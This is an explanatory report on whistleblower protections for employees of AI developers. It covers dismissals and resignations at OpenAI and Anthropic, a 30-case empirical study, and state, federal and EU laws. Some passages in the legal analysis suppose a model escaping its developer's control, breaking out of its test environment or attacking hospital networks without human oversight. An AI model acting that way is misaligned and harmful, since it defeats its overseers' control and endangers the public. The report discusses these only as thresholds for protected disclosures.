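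Altman's claim that OpenAI never enforced the provision may well be true. Former employees who believed they could lose millions had reason to stay quiet, so the company did not need to enforce it.

OpenAI soon promised never to cancel vested equity and to release former employees from non-disparagement agreements that restricted only the employee. A comment on *OpenAI Fallout*, another 2024 review of the affair, raised the possibility that some people had not been released. Anyone still under the agreement would have been unable to say so. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released people widely.

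### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Four of the signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked advanced AI companies to make four commitments:

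- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

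The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed, and a company cannot undo a publication. The signatories accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one existed, but they wanted employees to remain free to go public until then. Saunders' distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information makes the demand more reasonable, since most safety concerns can be explained without revealing how to copy a model.

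### Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT and had raised concerns about child safety. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that OpenAI maintains she sexually discriminated against a male employee. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI also said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

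The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving it is a warning to everyone still at the company.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers disputed this in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

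Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

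A researcher can share too much even with an approved evaluator, so OpenAI may have found a real breach. But unless employees know what the three did wrong, they may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible, which would also weaken the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November. The researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had already made people less willing to speak freely.

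At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on a new model until independent oversight was in place.

### Public resignations and protected disclosures

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race to build superintelligence first.

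Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested. But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what competition would lead it to do later.

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Two Anthropic team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Nolan. Anthropic's employees can therefore voice alarm about the technology under their own names, at least when the fear is general and the company's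 leaders share much of it.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

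A public resignation like these is different from a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who makes it and who receives it. Coxon and Robinson gave the public their judgment of companies and an industry. If an employee instead sends a regulator the records of a dangerous-chemistry test that the company falsified, the regulator has something specific to investigate. The employee may have legal protection and can perhaps stay anonymous and keep the job.

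Resigning in public attracts far more attention. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. But people who resign remain bound by their confidentiality agreements, so they have reason to keep their warnings general. They also can no longer see what happens inside the company.

### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

The best detailed evidence on what whistleblowers go through comes from other industries. In March 2026, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker published *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, which examined cases from 1978 to 2020. They chose the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. For each case, they filled in 58 fields about the person, the organization, the wrongdoing and the report, mostly from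 interviews and news coverage.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Made their first report outside the organization | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organization | At least 83% |

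The figures are ranges because information was missing for some cases. The lower figure excludes all of these cases, and the higher figure includes them.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization, but most eventually went outside. A study of a different group of whistleblowers found the same shift, so it is probably not limited to famous cases. It suggests that employees will often try a company's internal channel first and then go elsewhere, and that protection limited to internal reports would not cover them when they need it most.

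The whistleblowers' motives are less certain. Whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as principled, and Beri and Baker had to infer their motives even after comparing several accounts of each case. At least a third of the whistleblowers also seemed to have a grudge. Mixed motives matter less than they may seem to, because a resentful employee can still have accurate documents.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI:

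- pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty
- set penalties high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law
- forbid employers to retaliate
- offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence
- accept anonymous reports
- protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity
- give the office enough staff and money to process reports well
- publicize the program through press releases and mandatory training
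- build trust, for example through public endorsements
- advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43 percent of the cases, which supports protecting whistleblowers. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40 percent, which supports staffing the office properly. The data support rewards less well, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The argument for rewards therefore depends mainly on other research.

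Famous cases are a poor guide to how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. Dismissals and death threats make better news stories, which could raise the retaliation rate among famous cases. On the other hand, the lists leave out people whose reports failed and people who were too frightened to report. Successful anonymous whistleblowers are also less likely to become famous, so the low share who sought anonymity is weak evidence of how many employees would want it. Because all 30 people spoke up, the study cannot show how they differ from colleagues who knew the same facts and stayed silent.

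The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, the rate of retaliation in 30 cases could differ from the true rate by almost 20 percentage points by chance.

### What companies promise their employees

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the exit agreements became public. The policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns in good faith, offers an anonymous hotline and recognizes their right to report to government agencies. It meets part of the Right to Warn demands, but does not give employees a general right to publish confidential safety information when other channels fail.

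In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI, of seven leading developers, had published its full whistleblowing policy. California has since required large developers to give certain safety employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Anthropic made narrower promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages the risks of its most capable models. Under the October 2024 version, employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy, though this is less useful to an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that a clause existed. It had included such clauses in some severance agreements until that year.

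A ban on retaliation also does little when the company gives another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did with Beiermeister and the three researchers. A company that investigates the complaint itself is judging its own conduct. Promises about vested equity would not have helped Coxon, who lost his unvested Anthropic shares by leaving early. An employee on an H-1B visa has a more urgent problem, because an investigation may easily take longer than the 60-day grace period after a dismissal.

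## Working out whether a whistleblower is protected under current law

A company can change its whistleblowing policy at any time, so an employee with something to report also needs to know what the law guarantees. The United States has no general law for AI whistleblowers, so a lawyer would check several state and federal statutes. Under each one, protection depends on who the person is, what they want to report, who will receive the report, and how strong their grounds are. Failing to meet one of these conditions is usually enough to lose the protection. The lawyer would also check what the employee could win under each statute if the employer retaliated.

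| Law | Status | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Some safety employees of companies that train the largest models | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Any employee | A suspected violation of law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force; current version since January 26, 2022 | Employees, former employees and many individual contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger |
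| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same group as SB 53 | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 315 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force | Employees of public companies and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders and some related crimes |
| Dodd-Frank Act | In force | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A suspected violation of securities law |
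| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | A breach of EU law in the fields it covers |

### Who is reporting

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gives special protection to "covered employees," who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." An engineer who tests models for dangerous skills almost certainly qualifies, but a salesperson who comes across the test results in a shared folder almost certainly does not.

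Many employees fall somewhere between these two. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the theft of a model's weights is one type of critical safety incident. A broad reading would therefore protect everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would protect only specialists in catastrophic risk. A court may eventually have to decide between these readings, but that is little help to an employee who has to choose now whether to speak.

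Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers contractors, although developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. California's employment law also applies only to people whose contracts it governs, so someone who works remotely from Texas for a San Francisco company may not be covered.

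New York defines an employee much more broadly. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the statute, which includes former employees and individual contractors who work for the business and are not employers themselves. A freelance red-teamer would qualify, but probably not if they set up a firm and hired two assistants.

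The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies that have publicly traded shares or must file reports with the SEC, along with their subsidiaries. This includes Google, Microsoft and Meta. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Act's protection to employees of private firms that work for a public company. Staff at a developer that was private have to check whether it has since sold shares to the public.

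### A broken law or only a danger

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report something they have reasonable cause to believe breaks the law. Until 2026 it did not cover most concerns about advanced AI, because a company could build a very dangerous model without breaking any rule.

SB 53 gave frontier AI developers new legal duties, and any employee, whatever their job title, can now report a breach of them under section 1102.5. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows that a published safety claim is false therefore has a violation to report.

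The second change applies only to covered employees. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature set several conditions for that:

- The developer's model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
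- The harm would come from a single incident.
- The model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

A forecast of 50 deaths therefore falls short of the threshold, which requires at least 51. LawAI objects that a model might kill hundreds of people at different times without this counting as a single incident. It also notes that an attack by a model under human direction does not count, however large. The act also excludes lawful federal government activity, so an employee worried about a military use may have nothing to report under it.

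New York's law sets no minimum number of victims. It covers anything that the person reasonably believes is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety," and LawAI reads this as including significant harm to a single person. Before 2022, employees usually needed both a violation and a danger, but now either is enough. Under the old rule, according to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, judges routinely dismissed claims over violations that did not create a specific danger to public health. A general fear that AI might one day escape human control would probably still fail, since it is hard to call that danger specific.

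New York's AI safety law does not add to this protection. An early version of the bill would have protected employees and contractors who reported AI risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The legislature removed that section, and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained that the state's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section, but once the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, people will be able to report violations of it under section 740.

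Bores was largely right about New York. The state's labor law covers more people and more dangers than SB 53, although it doesn't require developers to set up an anonymous internal channel.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The whistleblower section of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies the definition of a covered employee and the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion from California's SB 53. Other employees can rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has also covered substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

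The two federal acts, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, deal with fraud, so reporting a danger is not enough on its own to be protected. They can apply if a company misleads its investors, for example by saying that a model passed a security test it had failed. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of shareholder fraud, mail, wire and bank fraud, and breaches of SEC rules. Dodd-Frank, passed in 2010, covers violations of securities law, including by private companies that sell shares to a few investors.

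### Who receives the report

A covered employee in California can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. New York's list is longer and clearer, and includes Congress, state legislatures, courts, police, prosecutors and public agencies.

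New York attaches a condition to outside reports. Before going to a public body, the person must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. They can skip this step if they face one of these situations:

- the danger is imminent and serious
- they reasonably believe that the company would destroy evidence or hide the practice
- a child's welfare is at risk
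- they reasonably believe that someone would get hurt
- they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

None of the American laws in the table protects someone for reporting to a journalist. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says SB 53 prohibits confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly, but the act only prohibits agreements that block reports to the recipients it lists. An employee who relied on the broader description could lose their job and have no legal claim. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticizes American law for punishing workers who choose the wrong audience.

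California's list also omits outside evaluators. Even if OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak for warning METR of a danger, SB 53 would probably not have protected him, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI's management. The same warning sent to his manager or the attorney general could have qualified for protection.

Dodd-Frank has the strictest rule. Digital Realty, a data center company, fired Paul Somers after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank because he had not reported to the SEC first. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect reports to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency. An employee with evidence of investor fraud should therefore consider writing to the SEC before telling a manager, or on the same day.

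#### The anonymous channel inside the company

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Illinois has the same rules.

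The monthly updates are useful because they show the employee when the company has stopped investigating and it is time to go to the state. The anonymity is weaker, because if only 20 people can use the channel and four of them worked on the model, the company can probably guess who wrote the report. LawAI notes that the act does not prohibit a company from trying to find out. A careful employee would leave out details that only they could know, or go to the attorney general instead.

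### How strong the grounds must be

Most of these laws protect people who turn out to be wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe," a standard LawAI considers favorable to whistleblowers. An engineer is in a good position with test results, a dated record of what they showed, and a sensible explanation of how the harm could happen, even if a later test finds less danger.

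Under SB 53, good faith is enough to use the internal channel, which is a lower standard than the act sets for protection against retaliation. An employee who sincerely but unreasonably believes that a model is dangerous can use the channel to report it anonymously, but has no claim under the act's ban on retaliation if the company works out who sent the report and fires them.

The size of the threatened harm is harder to establish than the danger itself. Nobody can reliably calculate whether a new model would injure 30 people or 300, and LawAI worries that the threshold will therefore discourage reports. The best response is to describe a realistic scenario and estimate its scale from past events. For instance, an engineer worried about attacks on hospital networks could cite how many patients earlier attacks affected.

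### What follows retaliation

SB 53 makes it fairly easy for a covered employee to win a case that gets to court. The employee has to show on the balance of the evidence that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If OpenAI or another developer said it had fired a covered employee for mishandling information, it would have to prove that it would have done so without the report.

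The employee can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. Getting back to work quickly would be especially valuable to an employee whose visa depends on the job. The court can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, a fine for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent than a lawsuit. A developer can owe up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's reporting rules, but LawAI found that the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation.

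In New York, someone who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order the company to give back the job, pay lost wages and benefits, cover legal costs, and pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can also award punitive damages if the company acted willfully or maliciously. New York counts threats to report a worker's immigration status as retaliation, and it forbids an employer to damage a former employee's chances of getting work elsewhere. But a person who sues without a basis in law or fact may have to pay the company's legal fees.

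Illinois's new AI law, SB 315, is less generous to whistleblowers than California's. It does not give individuals a right to sue, and it lacks California's rules on proof and temporary orders, so a dismissed employee would have to rely mainly on the general Whistleblower Act. The new law also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A judge might correct the error, but until then a person reporting to the state cannot be certain the report will stay confidential.

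Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can take the case to federal court if the department has not decided it after another 180 days. The act also overrides arbitration clauses signed before the dispute began. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer may be able to force a California claim into arbitration. Dodd-Frank offers double back pay, as well as a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the penalties if the SEC collects more than $1 million. People who never worked for the company can also claim the reward.

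### The late changes to SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that amendments made between September 2 and 5 limited protection to covered employees and narrowed the dangers they could report. The governor's expert panel had recommended in June that California protect all employees, contractors and third parties. According to an Assembly committee analysis, some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the bill.

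It is not clear who asked for the changes. The bill's author, state Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and the Senate withheld his office's correspondence. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared bad publicity and leaks of proprietary information. He defended the result as a balance, arguing that a broad law might let more people use its protection unfairly.

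The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called SB 53's narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads, and found that the federal laws protect contractors and cover ordinary safety hazards.

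These critics are right about who lost protection, but they overstate some other limits. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof that a catastrophe will happen. SB 53 explicitly protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger in advance, although the newspaper's comparison table lists reports made before any harm as unprotected. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

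### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation over the report. The whistleblower must have learned of the breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

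Article 87 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Before that date, they were protected only if the same conduct also broke rules that the directive already covered, such as those on product safety or privacy. They still need to report a breach, or a reasonable suspicion that one is very likely, so reporting a danger that the Act allows is not enough.

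This matters less than it may seem to, because the AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. A company that has found such a risk and done nothing about it is probably in breach of the Act. The law is less clear for a model that the company uses only internally, since these duties are tied to placing a model on the EU market.

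A whistleblower in the EU can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The directive also protects disclosures to the public, including to journalists, in three situations:

1. The person reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and got no appropriate action within the time limit. This is normally three months and can be six.
2. The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
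3. The person has reasonable grounds to believe that an official report would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

If the employer then takes action against the whistleblower, it must prove that its reasons were justified and unconnected with the report. Neither a confidentiality agreement nor an arbitration clause can take these rights away.

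The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Whistleblowers fill in an encrypted online form in any official EU language and can attach documents, without having to give a name. The office can ask them questions and send updates through a private inbox without learning who they are. Someone who reports to an EU body about a breach within the directive's scope gets the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority.

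A report about a developer's general-purpose model should go to the AI Office, while a complaint about how a bank or hospital uses an AI system usually belongs with a national regulator. National law determines how the directive works in practice, so a whistleblower in Germany would sue under the German Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023. They should check with a lawyer that the act covers the breach they are reporting.

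### An engineer who fears a cyberattack

Suppose an engineer tests a developer's new model, concludes that it could break into hospital networks and shut them down, and wants to tell someone. The developer has followed its published safety plan and described the risk accurately, so it has broken no law. The table assumes that the developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply.

| Place and status | Tells a manager | Tells a regulator | Tells a journalist |
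|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, employee responsible for safety risks | Protected if the attack would be catastrophic and the model would act without human oversight | Protected on the same conditions | Not protected |
| San Francisco, other employee | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| San Francisco, contractor | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York, employee | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected, normally only after telling a supervisor | Not protected |
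| New York, individual contractor | Same as an employee | Same as an employee | Not protected |
| Berlin, employee | Not protected without a suspected breach | Not protected without a suspected breach | Not protected without a suspected breach |
| Berlin, contractor | Same as an employee | Same as an employee | Same as an employee |

In San Francisco, whether SB 53 applies depends on who would control the attack. It may apply if the engineer fears that the model could attack hospitals on its own while carrying out another task, but it does not apply if they fear that a criminal gang would direct the model, even though the same patients would be in danger. The engineer in New York does not need to make this distinction, because the danger to the hospitals is specific either way.

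The Berlin engineer seems to have the weakest position, but a small change in the facts would reverse it. If the company had never properly assessed the model's hacking capabilities before releasing it in Europe, the engineer could report a suspected breach of the AI Act through the company's internal channel or to the AI Office. An employee is safer using the official channel than telling a manager informally, because an informal remark may not count as a report. A contractor may have no access to the internal channel but can go directly to the authority. The engineer could also go to a journalist if the danger were imminent or the authority had failed to act.

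Even without a breach, the Berlin engineer could appeal to the right to free expression. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of a Berlin nurse whose employer dismissed her after she filed a criminal complaint about poor care at a nursing home. The court weighed the public interest in her information against the harm to her employer. The outcome of such weighing is hard to predict, which makes it a poor basis for deciding to speak.

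If the company had played down the hacking results in its public report, it might have made a materially false statement, which every San Francisco employee could report to the attorney general. A worried employee should therefore compare what the company has published with what they know, which is often easier than showing that a disaster would injure more than 50 people.

### How much people have used these laws

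There is little public information about AI whistleblowers' use of these laws. California exempts employee reports from public records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, its attorney general must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes information about the reports the office has reviewed. The first one should show whether anyone is using SB 53, though a low number of reports could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to report. No court is publicly known to have decided who counts as a covered employee.

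In one prominent test of federal law, whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate whether OpenAI's employee agreements, including its exit agreements, broke a rule against obstructing reports to the agency. The rule applies to both public and private companies, and employees can invoke it even if they have no shareholder fraud to report yet.

New York has done the most to invite reports. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, which accepts anonymous reports. FingerLakes1's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) lists matters the office can act on, including data security, privacy, hacking and fraud. Her alert named no company or investigation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports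 that on November 17 James announced a unit to enforce AI law. Reporting could be more worthwhile if the unit's staff understand the technology, but they might still have nothing to enforce if the reported danger is legal.

LawAI sees the same problem in California. SB 53 may protect a person who warns of a catastrophe without giving anyone the power to prevent it, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

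The state AI laws also may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI regulation in court, and a draft bill in Congress would suspend state laws on model development for three years. New York's section 740 is safer from both, since it applies to every industry and does not mention AI.

### Why outside auditors get so little

Almost all of these laws restrict what an employer can do to a worker. An academic who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account doesn't work for the company, so whistleblower law generally doesn't stop the company from closing the account or suing the academic.

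SB 53 probably does not protect third-party evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. It defines a covered employee by the person's responsibility for risk and does not specify who must employ them, so someone from METR could try to claim protection. But the act requires notices in workplaces that the developer maintains and refers to reports made to a person with authority over the employee, which suggests that the legislature had the developer's own staff in mind. LawAI also concludes that the act does not protect evaluation providers.

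The yearly audits in Illinois begin in 2028, but the law does not protect auditors who report a danger. The developer can bind them to confidentiality and hire another firm the next year. The developer must send the attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor's findings do reach the state. But an auditor who discovers something outside the scope of the audit has no similar way to inform the state.

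Some exceptions apply. A lone consultant may count as an employee in New York, and Sarbanes-Oxley may protect an audit firm's employee who reports shareholder fraud at a public client. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets anyone, including a contractor, give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The act prevents liability for revealing the secret but does not protect a contractor from losing the contract.

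The EU directive helps contracted auditors most. It treats canceling a service contract as retaliation, so an evaluation firm's staff could have a claim if a developer canceled the firm's contract because they had reported a breach. A university researcher with no working relationship to the developer would find it much harder to rely on the directive and still depends on safe harbors that developers choose to offer.

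## Drafting a whistleblower law and an office to receive reports

An AI company in San Francisco can fire an engineer outside its safety teams for warning a regulator about a dangerous but lawful model. Two of the three proposals in Congress to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide would help that engineer.

### The three federal proposals

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman to support the bill, but it had not reached a floor vote by August 2026.

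In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to the defense authorization bill containing what Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical protections. Congress passes that bill every year, so it can include measures that would not get a vote on their own. But offering an amendment is easy, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists scores of amendments to the defense bill for June 24 alone. Each was "ordered to lie on the table," meaning a senator had filed it but the Senate had not taken it up.

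Whether the amendment survived is unconfirmed. The latest version of the defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. None of its nine division titles mentions AI whistleblowers, but the amendment's terms could be in a general part such as "Other Matters." The quickest check is to search the full text for "AI security vulnerability," a phrase from S. 1792 that a nearly identical amendment would probably keep.

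The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It would regulate advanced AI nationally and suspend many state laws. On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). A month later, one House member was still pressing for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The FRONTIER Act is mainly about safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors, so supporters of the draft's whistleblower section should check whether the bill includes it.

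| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Defense bill amendment | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can report | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Nearly the same | A violation of federal law |
| Protected people | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and contractors | People the company pays |
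| Recipients | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Inside and outside the company | Inside and outside the company |
| Forced arbitration | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Status | In a Senate committee | Filed in June 2026; inclusion in the final bill unconfirmed | Discussion draft |

### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The standard comes from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which protected federal employees who reported a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." The Senate committee that considered the act said, for example, that it would cover a nuclear engineer who warned that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was failing to protect the environment.

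Courts have taken a similar approach. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that a shortage of officers was making parks and a busy parkway less safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court asked how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It sent the case back to the civil service board, which ordered her reinstatement in 2011. Unlike SB 53, the court's test set no minimum number of victims, and it did not require proof that a catastrophe was coming.

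An employee at an AI company who fears that AI will one day escape human control is like the environmental official. An employee is closer to the nuclear engineer if they can show that a particular model broke out of its test environment twice last week and that the company plans to connect it to the internet on Monday. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) likewise expect that S. 1792 would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

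They argue that the law should protect people who report dangers that are legal, because legislation often lags behind technology. When Napster began letting people share music files in 1999, nobody could be sure whether it was legal, and the courts took years to settle the question for the services that followed. An employee at an AI company may have only days to decide whether to report a danger.

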